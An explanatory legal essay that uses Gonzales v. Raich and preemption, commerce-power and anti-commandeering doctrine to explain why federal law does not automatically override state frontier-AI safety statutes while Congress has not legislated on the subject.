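# Gonzales v. Raich and State Frontier-AI Laws: What Federal Supremacy Means When Congress Is Silent

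## Who can make law on a subject in the United States, and when does federal law win?

In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the US Supreme Court held that Congress may ban growing cannabis at home for medical use, even in states such as California whose laws allow it. Commentators often cite the case as proof that federal law overrides state law, and therefore as a warning to states that regulate the most powerful AI models. California and New York have both passed such laws, called frontier-AI statutes, which impose safety, transparency or reporting duties on the developers of those models.

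Congress has passed no act that regulates frontier-AI safety or displaces state rules on it, a situation best called federal silence. In 2025 some members proposed a moratorium, a federal law that would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years but set no federal rules in their place. On July 1 the Senate struck it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 (Hung 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*). Whether *Raich* threatens state AI laws depends on general rules of American constitutional law.

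### Listed powers and the police power

Congress and the state legislatures get their authority from different sources. Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists, such as coining money, establishing post offices and raising armies, which Chief Justice John Roberts gave as examples in a 2012 health insurance case, reprinted in Open Casebook's *NFIB v. Sebelius (2012)*. A federal statute that no listed power supports is invalid, even if it violates nobody's rights. The Tenth Amendment confirms that powers the Constitution does not give to the federal government stay with the states or the people.

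States, by contrast, do not get their power from the Constitution, Roberts explained, so they can punish street crime, run schools or decide where people may build without a clause authorizing it. The Constitution only limits their power, for instance by barring them from denying anyone the equal protection of the laws. Lawyers call this general authority the police power, and it covers laws that promote public health, safety and welfare.

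According to *Federalism & Algorithms* (2025), by the law professor Rubenstein, most state rules on AI fit easily under that heading. A state legislature therefore doesn't need federal permission to require AI developers to publish a safety plan. A developer who objects must point to something in federal law or the Constitution itself that takes away the state's authority.

The Commerce Clause gives Congress the power that matters most for both cannabis and AI, the power to regulate commerce "among the several States". The Supreme Court reads it to cover the channels of interstate commerce, the people and things that move in it, and activities that substantially affect it. The last category is broad. Roberts noted that the Court had let Congress regulate a farmer who grew wheat for himself and his livestock, and a loan shark who extorted money from a neighborhood butcher shop.

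The commerce power has limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), a briefing written for Congress, describes a 1995 case in which the Court held that a federal ban on guns near schools exceeded that power because the banned conduct did not substantially affect interstate commerce. In 2012, Chief Justice Roberts concluded that Congress could not use the Commerce Clause to make people buy health insurance, because the clause lets Congress regulate existing commercial activity but not force people to engage in it. The Court upheld the insurance requirement as a tax. Neither limit seems likely to prevent a federal AI law. A company that trains a large model and sells access to it across the country is already engaged in interstate commerce, so Congress could almost certainly regulate it.

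Congress can also influence states by attaching conditions to federal grants, as it did when it tied highway funds to a drinking age of 21. States must have a real choice about whether to accept the conditions.

### What the Supremacy Clause does

When two legislatures govern the same people, their laws will sometimes conflict. The Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, had no clear rule for deciding which law prevailed. According to the Constitution Annotated's *Article VI Supreme Law* (2022), a commentary published by the federal government, federal measures did not bind state courts unless the state's legislature had put them into effect, and James Madison complained that federal law was merely "recommendatory". The peace treaty of 1783 protected British creditors seeking to recover pre-war debts, but it was unclear whether the treaty overrode state laws that obstructed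 them.

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes the Constitution, federal laws made in pursuance of it, and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land." Judges in every state must follow them, even when state law conflicts with them.

The Supremacy Clause is a rule for judges who face two conflicting laws, and it gives Congress no power to legislate. The U.S. Supreme Court relied partly on this point in *Murphy v. Nat'l Collegiate Athletic Ass'n* (2018), which concerned a federal statute that barred states from authorizing sports betting. The Court rejected the argument that the statute simply displaced state law, as federal statutes often do, because a federal provision must meet two conditions to have that effect. First, it must rest on a power that the Constitution gives to Congress, and "pointing to the Supremacy Clause will not do". Second, it must regulate private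 people or companies. The betting provision gave private people no rights and placed no restrictions on them. It was an order to state legislatures, which the anti-commandeering rule forbids Congress to give.

Courts separate two questions that talk of "federal supremacy" tends to conflate: whether Congress may legislate on a subject, and whether it has legislated in a way that displaces the particular state law. If Congress lacks the power, the state wins, because federal directives take priority only when the Constitution authorizes them, as the National Constitution Center notes in its guide to the Supremacy Clause. Even if Congress has the power, the state law stands unless a federal law displaces it.

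Immigration shows how much depends on whether Congress has used its power. Federal power over immigration is about as strong as federal power gets. Yet in 1976 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against employing people who had no right to live in the country. *Federal Preemption*, a legal primer for Congress (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), says the Court did so because the federal immigration statute of the time contained no rules on who was eligible to work. Congress later wrote such rules, and in 2012 the Court struck down an Arizona provision that prohibited unauthorized immigrants from seeking work, because it conflicted with those rules. Congress had the same constitutional power in both years but had used much more of it by 2012. Some state law survived even with the federal rules in place. In 2011 the Court let Arizona revoke the business licenses of employers who hired people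 without work authorization.

### Express, conflict and field preemption

The displacement of state law by federal law is called preemption, and courts sort it into three kinds.

In express preemption, Congress says in a statute that it overrides state laws on some matter. For example, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from making laws about an airline's prices, routes or services. In 1992 the Supreme Court applied it to stop a state from enforcing guidelines on the content and format of fare advertisements.

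Conflict preemption occurs when the federal and state rules cannot both operate, even without such wording. Justia's *Concurrent Federal and State Jurisdiction* describes the classic case, *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824), in which the Court struck down a New York law that kept federally licensed steamboats out of the state's waters. Sometimes nobody could obey both rules. In other cases a company could obey both, but the state rule interferes with what Congress was trying to achieve. That can happen when Congress has set a federal ceiling, a standard that states may not exceed, and a state demands more.

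Lawyers call this looser version obstacle preemption, and it has critics on the Court. Justice Clarence Thomas has rejected it as inconsistent with the Constitution because it lets judges invalidate state laws based on general ideas about what Congress wanted that appear nowhere in the statute's text. The objection matters for AI because developers would probably argue obstacle preemption if Congress passed a short statute about American leadership in AI that doesn't mention state law.

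Field preemption goes further than either. It applies when federal regulation is so thorough, or the national interest so dominant, that states may not add any rule, even one that matches the federal rule. On that basis, the Court struck down an Arizona provision in 2012 that made it a state crime to break the federal rule that noncitizens must carry registration papers.

A field can be narrower than it first appears, though. Federal law occupies the field of nuclear safety, but in 1983 the Court upheld a California law that blocked new nuclear plants until a state agency found that there would be adequate means to store and dispose of their spent fuel. The Court rejected power companies' argument that states had no say over nuclear plants. It upheld the law because California was concerned with the economics of nuclear power and had not set out to regulate radiation hazards.

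The three kinds of preemption overlap, and a statute with an express preemption clause can still displace other state laws by implication. Adkins and colleagues warn Congress about this, citing a car-safety case from 2000 in which the Court held that federal law preempted lawsuits the statute's express clause did not cover.

All three also work the same way, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Murphy*. Congress passes a law that imposes restrictions or confers rights on private actors, a state law conflicts with it, and the federal law prevails. Even the airline statute, which reads like an order to the states, in substance gives airlines a federal right to set fares and routes free of state control. A developer who claims that federal law preempts a frontier-AI statute must therefore identify a federal rule that gives AI developers a right or duty at odds with the state's demands. When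 federal law is silent on frontier safety, there is no such rule. Rubenstein concludes that the absence of federal law cannot preempt state law.

When the reach of a federal statute is unclear, judges sometimes favor the state by applying a presumption against preemption. Under this presumption, federal law does not displace a state's police power unless that was the "clear and manifest purpose of Congress". It is hard to know how much this protects states. The Supreme Court has called the presumption a cornerstone of its case law, but it has also decided a string of preemption cases without mentioning it. In 2016 the Court suggested that the presumption does not apply when a statute contains an express preemption clause, and the federal appeals courts have since disagreed about what that means.

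Rubenstein thinks it is far from clear that the presumption would help a state that regulates the most powerful AI models. States ordinarily protect their residents from harm, but rules for those models also affect national interests. This uncertainty has little practical effect on state frontier-AI statutes for now, because courts use the presumption to interpret federal statutes and Congress has not passed one on the subject.

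### The dormant Commerce Clause and executive orders

A state law can also fail without being preempted. Courts read the Commerce Clause to bar states from discriminating against interstate commerce or unduly burdening it, even when Congress has not acted. This doctrine, the dormant Commerce Clause, has its own tests and is an obvious basis for challenging a state AI law when there is no federal statute on the subject.

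An executive order is a written directive from the president, addressed mainly to federal officials. Under the Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, federal laws and treaties prevail over state law. The clause does not mention executive orders, and Rubenstein explains that they generally do not qualify as "Laws" under it, although they can bind the federal government. To preempt state law, a federal measure has to create a conflict of law for private parties, and none of the AI orders by Presidents Biden and Trump that he examined did so.

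The Supreme Court has refused to let a president displace state law even to carry out a treaty obligation. *Medellin v. Texas* (2008) arose after the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexican nationals convicted in state courts and that they were entitled to have their cases reviewed. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum stating that state courts would give effect to the ruling. Texas courts declined to review the case of Medellin, one of the 51, because their procedural rules barred his late claim. The Supreme Court sided with Texas. It accepted that the president had compelling reasons, but held that his authority must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither supplied it here. Although the case concerned a memorandum rather than an executive order, the same requirement applies to any presidential action.

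Kim (2015), in *Immigration Separation of Powers and the President's Power to Preempt*, notes that on the traditional view only Congress may displace state law, but that the Court has extended the power to some executive action. An executive order can preempt state law if it is valid, which requires a basis in a statute or in the president's own constitutional powers (Better Balance, *An Introduction to Federal Preemption*, 2017). Federal agencies can also preempt state law through binding regulations when Congress has given them the authority to make those regulations. The order against state AI laws that President Trump signed in December 2025 therefore needs a basis in a statute or in his constitutional powers to preempt them.

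*Raich* was about the limits of Congress's power. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 (CSA), the main federal drug law, already banned the cannabis in question. According to the Congressional Research Service, the patients sued to stop federal officials from enforcing that ban against them, arguing that it exceeded Congress's power under the Commerce Clause. They lost. Nobody in the case had asked the Court to strike down California's law. There is little doubt that Congress could regulate frontier-AI developers, but it has passed no act on frontier safety. *Raich* does not explain what could defeat a state law on a subject where Congress has not legislated.

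## What did the Supreme Court decide in Gonzales v. Raich?

California prohibited cannabis in 1913, earlier than most states. In 1996 it became the first state to authorize limited medical use, when its voters passed Proposition 215, now called the Compassionate Use Act. The act is a state exemption, a law that lifts the state's own ban on some conduct. Patients who grow or possess cannabis on a doctor's recommendation, and their caregivers, are exempt from the state's criminal bans on growing and possessing it. The act also protects doctors from state punishment for recommending the drug. By 2005 at least nine states authorized medical cannabis.

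Federal law had no such exemption. The CSA sorts drugs into five schedules by their medical uses, potential for abuse and effects on the body and mind. Congress put cannabis in Schedule I, the category for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Growing, distributing or possessing a Schedule I drug is a federal crime except in approved research.

### The raid and the lawsuit

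Diane Monson grew six cannabis plants at her home in California on her doctor's recommendation. On August 15, 2002, county deputy sheriffs and agents of the federal Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) came to her home. After investigating, the deputies concluded that her plants were legal under California law. According to SCOTUSblog, a news site that covers the Supreme Court, the Butte County district attorney phoned the regional federal prosecutor and called the planned seizure "wrong-headed, stupid, and high-handed." After a three-hour standoff, the federal agents cut the plants down while Monson read California's Compassionate Use Act aloud.

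Monson and another patient, Angel Raich, sued the US attorney general and the head of the DEA. Raich could not grow her own cannabis and got it free from two caregivers. Her doctor believed that stopping cannabis would cause her excruciating pain and might kill her. According to the Court's opinion, the patients wanted an order to stop federal officials from enforcing the CSA against them for possessing, obtaining or making cannabis for their own medical use. They based their case on their compliance with California's law.

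A federal district court denied the patients a preliminary injunction, which would have protected them while the case continued. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from California, reversed by a divided vote. The majority thought the patients would probably win because growing and using cannabis within one state, on a doctor's advice and without selling it, was a "separate and distinct class of activities" from drug trafficking. The government took the case to the Supreme Court.

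By then the patients accepted that Congress had the power to pass the CSA and that all its provisions were valid. They argued only that Congress could not apply the ban to people like them, an argument lawyers call an as-applied challenge. The Court rejected this challenge by six votes to three on June 6, 2005. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the majority opinion for five justices, and Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result for different reasons.

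### From wheat to cannabis

Stevens called the facts troubling and acknowledged the patients' strong arguments that they would suffer irreparable harm. But he said the Court had to decide whether Congress's power over the interstate drug market covered the part of that market supplied with drugs grown and used locally, not whether enforcing the ban against these patients was wise.

Congress could regulate the patients' cannabis only under the broadest branch of the commerce power, which covers activities that substantially affect interstate commerce. Stevens relied mainly on *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942). In 1938 Congress had limited wheat production to prevent surpluses and the resulting low prices. Filburn, a farmer, had an allotment of 11.1 acres for his 1941 crop, but he sowed 23 and planned to use the excess on his own farm. He argued that Congress could regulate wheat grown for sale but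 not wheat that would never leave the farm.

A unanimous Court disagreed in 1942. A farmer who grows wheat for his own use doesn't need to buy any, and he may sell it if prices rise. One farm's effect on the national market is trivial, but the combined effect of every farmer in the same position is not. Adding up the effects of similar conduct in this way is called aggregation, and it means that a person can't escape federal regulation by showing that his own contribution is tiny.

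Stevens read *Wickard* to mean that Congress may regulate local activity that produces nothing for sale if it concludes that leaving the activity alone would undercut its regulation of the interstate market. He called the parallels with *Raich* "striking." Cannabis, like wheat, is fungible (one batch can substitute for another) and has a large national market, though an illegal one. High demand could draw home-grown cannabis into that market, just as high prices could draw in home-grown wheat. Congress had wanted to stabilize the wheat market and eliminate the cannabis market, but Stevens considered this difference irrelevant because the power to regulate commerce in a product includes the power to prohibit that commerce.

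The patients pointed out that the wheat law exempted small farms, that Filburn ran a commercial farm while they sold nothing, and that the 1942 Court had evidence of how home-grown wheat affected prices. Stevens accepted that these differences were real but thought none changed the result. Congress's decision to spare small farms did not show that it lacked the power to regulate them. The earlier Court had not treated Filburn's home-use wheat as part of his commercial business. As for evidence, Congress had found in the CSA that local distribution and possession of drugs increase interstate traffic, and that drugs made within a state cannot be told apart from drugs made elsewhere.

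### How much Congress had to prove

The standard of review made the government's task much easier. Stevens explained that under the rational-basis test, judges ask only whether Congress had a rational basis for thinking that an activity, taken in the aggregate, substantially affects interstate commerce, not whether it actually does. Congress also did not need to make a specific finding about medical cannabis.

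Stevens had little trouble finding that Congress had a rational basis for believing that leaving out local growing and possession would open a "gaping hole" in the CSA. Congress had designed the CSA as a closed system in which nobody may make, distribute or possess a listed drug except as the act allows. Officers would struggle to tell home-grown cannabis from cannabis grown elsewhere, and some home-grown cannabis could pass from patients to recreational users.

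The opinion supported this fear with details of California's rules. The state let patients keep eight ounces of dried cannabis and grow six mature or 12 immature plants, but cities and counties could allow more. Oakland, where Raich lived, allowed three pounds, nearly 20 times the amount she said she used in a week. The 1996 act also let doctors recommend cannabis for any illness it relieves, which Stevens thought broad enough to cover some recreational use. He expected surplus cannabis to reach the national market, where Americans had spent $10.5 billion in 2000, by a White House estimate. He did not show how much medical cannabis had entered that market, and the rational-basis test did not require him to.

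### Lopez and Morrison

The patients relied heavily on two recent cases in which the Court had limited the commerce power. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the case about guns near schools, the government had argued that guns there could lead to violent crime, which could in turn harm the national economy. The Court rejected that reasoning because it would let Congress regulate almost anything. In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Court struck down a federal provision that let victims of gender-motivated violence sue their attackers.

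Stevens distinguished *Lopez* and *Morrison* partly because the challengers in those cases had attacked an entire statute or provision, whereas Raich and Monson asked the Court to block individual applications of a scheme they admitted was valid. Under earlier decisions, once Congress has power over a class of activities, courts may not exempt particular instances because they are trivial.

Stevens also reasoned that neither earlier law regulated economic activity. He found that the CSA regulates exactly what a dictionary defined as economics, "the production, distribution, and consumption of commodities." The Court had also said in *Lopez* that the gun ban was not an essential part of a larger regulation of economic activity that would be undercut without it. Stevens concluded that the ban on home-grown cannabis was such a part. The gun law was a short statute about a single subject, while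 the CSA covered scores of drugs and set rules for registration, production quotas, security and prescriptions.

### The Supremacy Clause passage

The Ninth Circuit had defined the patients' activity partly by its compliance with California law. Stevens wrote that this compliance did not put the activity beyond Congress's reach because, under the Supremacy Clause, federal power over commerce is superior to a state's power to provide for its residents' welfare.

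In this passage, Stevens was answering the patients' argument that Congress had no need, and therefore no power, to regulate their cannabis because, they said, California had isolated it from the wider market and was policing it. He replied that a state cannot shrink the commerce power by permitting something, just as states cannot enlarge it by welcoming federal regulation. In *Morrison*, for example, the Court struck down a federal law even though 38 states had supported it. Out of context, the passage can look like a ruling that federal law had overridden California's, but its point was narrower.

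He also noted that California had adopted its stricter controls on medical cannabis 34 years after Congress passed the CSA, and he did not see how they could retroactively take away a power Congress already had. California's permission therefore gave the patients no defense against federal law. Stevens did not ask whether Congress had intended to displace the Compassionate Use Act or whether the two statutes could both operate, questions a court would have to ask before holding a state law preempted.

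### Scalia's separate route

Scalia agreed with the result but thought the majority's explanation was incomplete. He reasoned that activities that merely affect interstate commerce are not interstate commerce, so the Commerce Clause alone cannot give Congress power over them. In his view, that power comes from the Necessary and Proper Clause, which lets Congress pass laws that help carry out its listed powers. The majority had also mentioned this clause, but Scalia based his argument on it.

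Justice Scalia argued that Congress may regulate local activity that is not economic and does not by itself substantially affect interstate commerce, if it needs to do so to make its regulation of an interstate market effective. His example was *United States v. Darby*, a 1941 case about labor standards. Congress could bar goods from interstate commerce if their makers had violated federal wage and hour rules, so it could also make employers keep records, even of transactions within one state, to show that they had complied.

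Scalia could therefore accept that simply possessing cannabis is not an economic activity. Congress was trying to eliminate the interstate market, and he described home-grown cannabis as "never more than an instant" away from it. In his view, banning all possession was a reasonable way to eliminate that market, and Congress did not have to trust California to keep medical cannabis separate.

Scalia wrote that this power has limits. Congress can use it only to support a real regulation of an interstate market, and only as far as that regulation requires. Congress also may not use it to violate state sovereignty. For this limit, Scalia cited the two 1990s cases behind the anti-commandeering rule. The patients and the dissenters objected that Congress was regulating a subject usually left to states, but he did not think that was enough to violate state sovereignty. The CSA applied to the patients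 directly and did not require California to ban anything.

### The dissents

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote the main dissent, and Chief Justice William Rehnquist and Justice Clarence Thomas joined most of it. O'Connor said she would have voted against California's medical cannabis initiative but thought states should be free to try such experiments. She objected mainly to letting Congress protect a doubtful rule by placing it inside a comprehensive statute. She argued that this would reward Congress for legislating broadly and reduce *Lopez* to a "drafting guide." Under that approach, Congress could have banned guns in school zones by banning gun possession or transfer nationwide.

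She also thought Stevens's definition of economic activity would cover almost everything productive that people do at home. Parents who look after their own children are replacing paid daycare, and people who play charades are replacing movie tickets. She argued that if affecting market demand is enough to make an activity economic, the commerce power has no real limit.

O'Connor read *Wickard* more narrowly than the majority did. The wheat law had exempted small plantings, so the 1942 Court had never approved federal control over production on the scale of a home garden. The parties in that case had also agreed on figures showing that farm use could change the amount of wheat sent to market by as much as 20 percent. She found no comparable evidence in *Raich*. In a 2002 federal study, registered patients made up less than 0.5 percent of the population in four California counties and less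 than 0.05 percent in Alaska, Hawaii and Oregon. The government cited an estimate of more than 100,000 medical users in California but did not say what share of the national market they represented.

O'Connor had a strong point about the evidence, because the majority relied mostly on plausible predictions. She and Stevens disagreed about who should bear the risk of missing evidence. She wanted the government to justify entering an area that states traditionally control. He thought a rational prediction by Congress was enough, and that demanding detailed findings about every substance would be impractical in a statute that originally put 80 other substances in Schedule I alongside cannabis.

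Stevens also argued that the dissent's logic would extend beyond medical use, because a doctor's recommendation does not change whether a plant in someone's garden counts as commerce. If Congress could not regulate growing cannabis at home for medical use, it also could not regulate growing it for recreation, or growing or making any other drug for personal use. He said nobody had suggested that the CSA was a broad statute written to disguise local rules. Scalia added that a ban on guns only within 1,000 feet of schools could hardly be a necessary part of any sensible regulation of the interstate gun market.

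Thomas wrote separately and would have gone further than O'Connor. He argued that when the Constitution was written, "commerce" meant buying, selling and bartering goods, and transporting them for those purposes, which did not include growing plants. Raich and Monson had not bought or sold their cannabis, and it had never left California. If Congress could regulate that, he warned, it could regulate "virtually anything."

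Justice Thomas also thought the Necessary and Proper Clause did not help the government. He required an obvious and direct connection between the ban on marijuana grown and used within a state and the regulation of interstate trade. California had created identification cards, a registry of cardholders and rules for doctors, and he argued that these made patients a separate group that Congress did not need to reach. Stevens objected that this would turn the Supremacy Clause "on its head," because the scope of a federal power would depend on how carefully each state regulated the same conduct, and Congress could lose authority whenever a state chose to regulate.

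### What the Court left undecided

The Court vacated the Ninth Circuit's judgment, which had favored the patients, and sent their case back for further proceedings. It did not decide whether the CSA preempted the Compassionate Use Act or declare any part of California's law invalid, and the state exemption stayed in force.

Some language in the separate opinions can obscure this. O'Connor wrote that the Court was approving an application of the CSA that "extinguishes" California's experiment. Federal enforcement could defeat the state act's practical purpose for a patient whose plants the DEA destroyed, but O'Connor was describing that effect, not a ruling on the state statute. Scalia quoted a 1976 decision saying that Congress may regulate private conduct even when doing so preempts contrary state choices. That statement concerned Congress's power and did not settle whether Congress had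 displaced California's exemption.

The Supreme Court did not rule on the patients' two other arguments because the Ninth Circuit had not considered them. The patients had argued that the Due Process Clause of the Fifth Amendment protected their access to the drug, and that medical necessity gave them a defense.

The Court also took no position on whether cannabis belonged in Schedule I. Stevens acknowledged that the patients' evidence of its medical value, if found credible at trial, would cast serious doubt on the findings that placed cannabis there. He pointed them to the administrative procedure for reclassifying drugs and to the democratic process. A different classification would not have removed Congress's power to regulate cannabis, because the CSA also regulates drugs that doctors routinely prescribe.

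### Does Raich still stand?

The most important later limit on the commerce power came in the 2012 health insurance case, *NFIB v. Sebelius*, which barred Congress from using that power to force people into commerce. That rule would not have helped Raich and Monson, who were already growing or using cannabis when the government acted. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) criticizes *Raich* for reading the Necessary and Proper Clause too generously, but concludes that the decision remains good law, though *NFIB* may have ruled out some ways of extending it.

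Thomas has continued to question the decision. When the Court declined to hear another cannabis case, *Standing Akimbo v. United States*, in 2021, he wrote a statement suggesting that the justices should revisit *Raich*. According to *SCOTUS* (2025), an article by NORML, which campaigns for legal cannabis, he argued that federal policies since 2005 had "greatly undermined" the Court's reasoning. A statement by one justice does not change the law, but it gave cannabis businesses an argument to test in court.

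In *Canna Provisions v. Bondi*, four businesses that grew, made or sold cannabis under Massachusetts licensing rules argued that Congress had abandoned the comprehensive ban on which *Raich* depended. For about a decade, Congress's yearly spending bills had barred the Justice Department from using the money to prevent listed states from carrying out their medical cannabis laws. Congress had also let the District of Columbia set up a medical program. The businesses also said that 23 states now had regulated markets for recreational cannabis, that these markets had reduced illegal interstate trade, and that labels and tracking made legal cannabis easy to identify.

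The Court of Appeals for the First Circuit rejected the challenge on May 27, 2025. Chief Judge Barron (2025), in *Canna Provisions, Inc. v. Bondi*, pointed out that the spending provision covered only medical cannabis, while the businesses wanted protection for recreational sales too. More importantly, their activity was commercial. Stevens had relied on the CSA being comprehensive to explain why Congress could reach patients who sold nothing. The court held that *Raich* did not require the government to make the same showing for businesses that sell cannabis.

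The changes in state markets did not help the businesses either. Barron asked whether Congress could still rationally conclude that local cannabis businesses affect the interstate market, and found that it could. The businesses were seeking a much larger exemption than the patients had sought in 2005. Evidence that might persuade Congress to change the CSA was not necessarily enough for a court to declare that Congress had lost its power, which makes it hard to overcome the rational-basis test with new facts.

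The businesses then asked the Supreme Court to hear their case. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supported their request in *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners* (Berry, Skorup and Xenos, 2025), which set out the question of whether to overrule the rational-basis holding in *Raich*. The Court refused on December 15, 2025 (Law360, *Canna Provisions, Inc., et al., Petitioners, v. Pamela J. Bondi, Attorney General*, 2025). It takes four justices to accept a case, and JURIST's *US Supreme Court declines to hear challenge to federal marijuana laws* (2025) reports that this one fell short. The Court gave no reasons and no justice published a dissent, according to the law firm Harris Sliwoski's *Canna Provisions v. Bondi R.I.P*. The refusal made the First Circuit's ruling final and left lower courts bound by the 2005 *Raich* decision, though it does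 not mean that the justices approve of that decision.

Litigation over home distilling has since given the Court another opportunity to reconsider *Raich*. An 1868 federal law bans distilling spirits at home. As Husch Blackwell's *Home Distilling in the United States* recounts, a hobbyists' association and one of its members, Scott McNutt, sued in Texas in 2023. A district judge ruled the next year that neither the taxing power nor the Commerce Clause supported the ban. The judge read *Raich* to require a comprehensive regulatory regime before Congress could regulate such noncommercial activity. Dorf on Law's *Growing Wheat or Weed is Economic Activity, and so is Making Booze* (2026) argues that the judge combined several alternative grounds into a single test that no earlier case required. It contends that home distilling is economic activity, just as growing wheat is, and that Congress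 can plainly regulate it.

On April 10, 2026, the Fifth Circuit ruled against the federal ban on home distilling. It did not consider whether the ban was valid under *Raich*, because the government had not appealed the Commerce Clause part of the lower court's ruling. Somin (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Strikes Down Federal Law Banning Home Alcohol Distilleries*, notes that this limits the decision's importance. Eleven days later, the Sixth Circuit upheld the ban in a separate case brought by John Ream, an Ohio brewpub owner.

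Ream asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Raich* or at least narrow it. *Brief of the Manhattan Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioner* (Shapiro and Burrus, 2026) is devoted to that request. The Justice Department urged the Court to avoid the question and review the Texas case instead. On October 19, 2026, the Court agreed to do so (Kunzelman, 2026, *Supreme Court agrees to review a Reconstruction-era ban on distilling spirits*). The question in the Justice Department's petition is whether the ban is necessary and proper for collecting federal taxes (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026).

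The Court can answer that question without ruling on the commerce power. A narrow reading of the Necessary and Proper Clause could still weaken Scalia's reasoning in *Raich*, since he relied on the same clause. If the Court overruled *Raich*, Congress would lose some of its power over what people grow or make at home for themselves, but would keep its power over companies that sell across state lines.

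## Why did California's cannabis law survive Raich?

Both before and after the Supreme Court ruled against Diane Monson, growing cannabis at home in California on a doctor's recommendation was a federal crime but not a state crime. California and the United States each have their own criminal laws, police, prosecutors and courts, so a person can break one government's law while obeying the other's. The Compassionate Use Act exempted patients only from California's ban.

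The Constitution bars Congress from ordering California to ban medical cannabis again. Federal lawyers could have asked a court to hold that the CSA preempted the state exemption, but a section of the CSA makes preemption difficult to establish. The Justice Department did not seek such a ruling after *Raich*. Two California counties, an Oregon employer and a Michigan city did argue preemption, with mixed results.

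### Congress cannot order a state to ban cannabis

The anti-commandeering rule says that Congress may not order states to enact, keep or enforce laws. The U.S. Supreme Court explained the rule's basis in *Murphy*, the sports betting case: the Constitution does not give Congress the power to give orders to state governments. Under the Articles of Confederation, Congress could for the most part act only on the states. The framers replaced that system with one in which Congress governs people directly.

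The Court first relied on this rule to decide a case in *New York v. United States* (1992), which concerned low-level radioactive waste. A federal law required states, in certain circumstances, either to take ownership of the waste or to regulate it as Congress instructed. The Court held that both options were orders to a state government, and that no federal interest, however strong, could justify such orders. Justice O'Connor wrote the opinion, and she later wrote the main dissent in *Raich*.

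*Printz v. United States* (1997) extended the rule from legislatures to police. Congress had required state and local officers to run background checks on handgun buyers. The Court struck down the requirement, even though the work was routine and involved no policymaking. For the same reason, Congress could not have required the county deputies who came to Monson's home in 2002 to help the DEA destroy her plants.

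In *Murphy*, the Court considered whether Congress may forbid a state to repeal a law. The 1992 federal statute did not make sports betting itself a federal crime. New Jersey legalized sports betting in 2012, and the sports leagues sued and won. In 2014 the state tried again by repealing its ban on betting by adults at racetracks and Atlantic City casinos. The leagues argued that this selective repeal still authorized sports betting.

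The Court agreed with the leagues on that point, which led it to strike down the federal statute. If repealing a ban counts as authorizing the activity, a federal law against authorization forces the state to keep its ban. The leagues replied that the statute only prohibited states from acting, whereas the laws in *New York* and *Printz* had required them to act. Justice Samuel Alito called this distinction "empty." If Congress ordered some states to pass a betting ban and others to keep theirs, he saw no reason to think the first order would intrude more on a state than the second.

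California's Compassionate Use Act, like New Jersey's 2014 law, lifted a state ban for some people and left it in place for everyone else. A federal law forbidding states to exempt medical cannabis patients would have faced the same objection.

Under *Murphy*, a federal provision can preempt state law only if it rests on a power of Congress and, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering*, directly regulates private actors, not states. The betting provision failed that test. The CSA's cannabis ban passes because the commerce power supports it, as the Court held in *Raich*, and because it forbids people to grow, sell or possess the drug. The ban can therefore displace a state law that conflicts with it.

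The U.S. Supreme Court gave two practical reasons for the anti-commandeering rule, and both apply to cannabis. The first is that voters should know whom to blame for a law, which is hard when a state acts only because Congress told it to. The second is that Congress has to weigh the costs of enforcement against the benefits when it must pay for enforcement itself. If Congress wants medical cannabis patients arrested in a state that has chosen not to arrest them, it must pay federal officers to do it, and voters can hold Congress responsible for the arrests.

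Congress can still influence states. It may offer them a choice between running a program to federal standards and leaving the job to a federal agency, as it did with surface coal mining. It can also put conditions on federal funding. One bill, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026), would have withheld certain federal funds from states that allow people to buy recreational cannabis or possess it in public.

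### The CSA's own rule on state law

Congress addressed state drug laws when it passed the CSA in 1970. Under 21 U.S.C. § 903, no provision of the act's main part shows an intent to occupy the field and exclude state law on the same subject, unless there is a "positive conflict" between that provision and a state law so that the two "cannot consistently stand together."

This wording rules out field preemption. A state law is not preempted merely because it deals with drugs, even though the federal scheme is as detailed as Justice Stevens described in *Raich*. A challenger has to show that the state law conflicts with a particular federal provision.

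In 1970 the state laws in question were mostly bans. In 1971 an official asked the Washington State Attorney General's Office whether the new federal act had displaced the state's existing drug laws. The office considered the section and found no positive conflict. The section also covers laws that narrow a ban, because it applies to any state law on the subject that would otherwise be within the state's authority.

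Courts have disagreed about what counts as a positive conflict. On a narrow reading, a conflict exists only when nobody could obey both the state and the federal law. A state exemption easily passes that test because it doesn't require anyone to use cannabis, so a Californian can obey both laws by abstaining.

On a broader reading, the section also covers obstacle preemption, so a state law fails if it interferes with what Congress was trying to achieve. Challengers can then argue that Congress wanted to eliminate the cannabis market and that state exemptions help it grow. But a state with no cannabis law at all would hinder Congress at least as much. Congress cannot make a state pass a ban, so it is hard to see how repealing part of one creates an unlawful obstacle.

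### How courts applied the rule

In *County of San Diego v. San Diego NORML* (2008), San Diego and San Bernardino counties argued that the CSA preempted California's medical cannabis laws. A 2003 state law required counties to issue identification cards to patients who wanted them, so police could see that a cardholder was exempt from state drug charges. A California appeals court held that the counties could challenge only the provisions that imposed duties on them, which meant the card program.

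The court adopted the narrow reading of section 903 and found no positive conflict, since a county could issue cards without violating the CSA. It added that the counties would lose even under the obstacle test. A card identified people whom California had chosen not to punish and gave them no protection from federal officers. The California Supreme Court and the US Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

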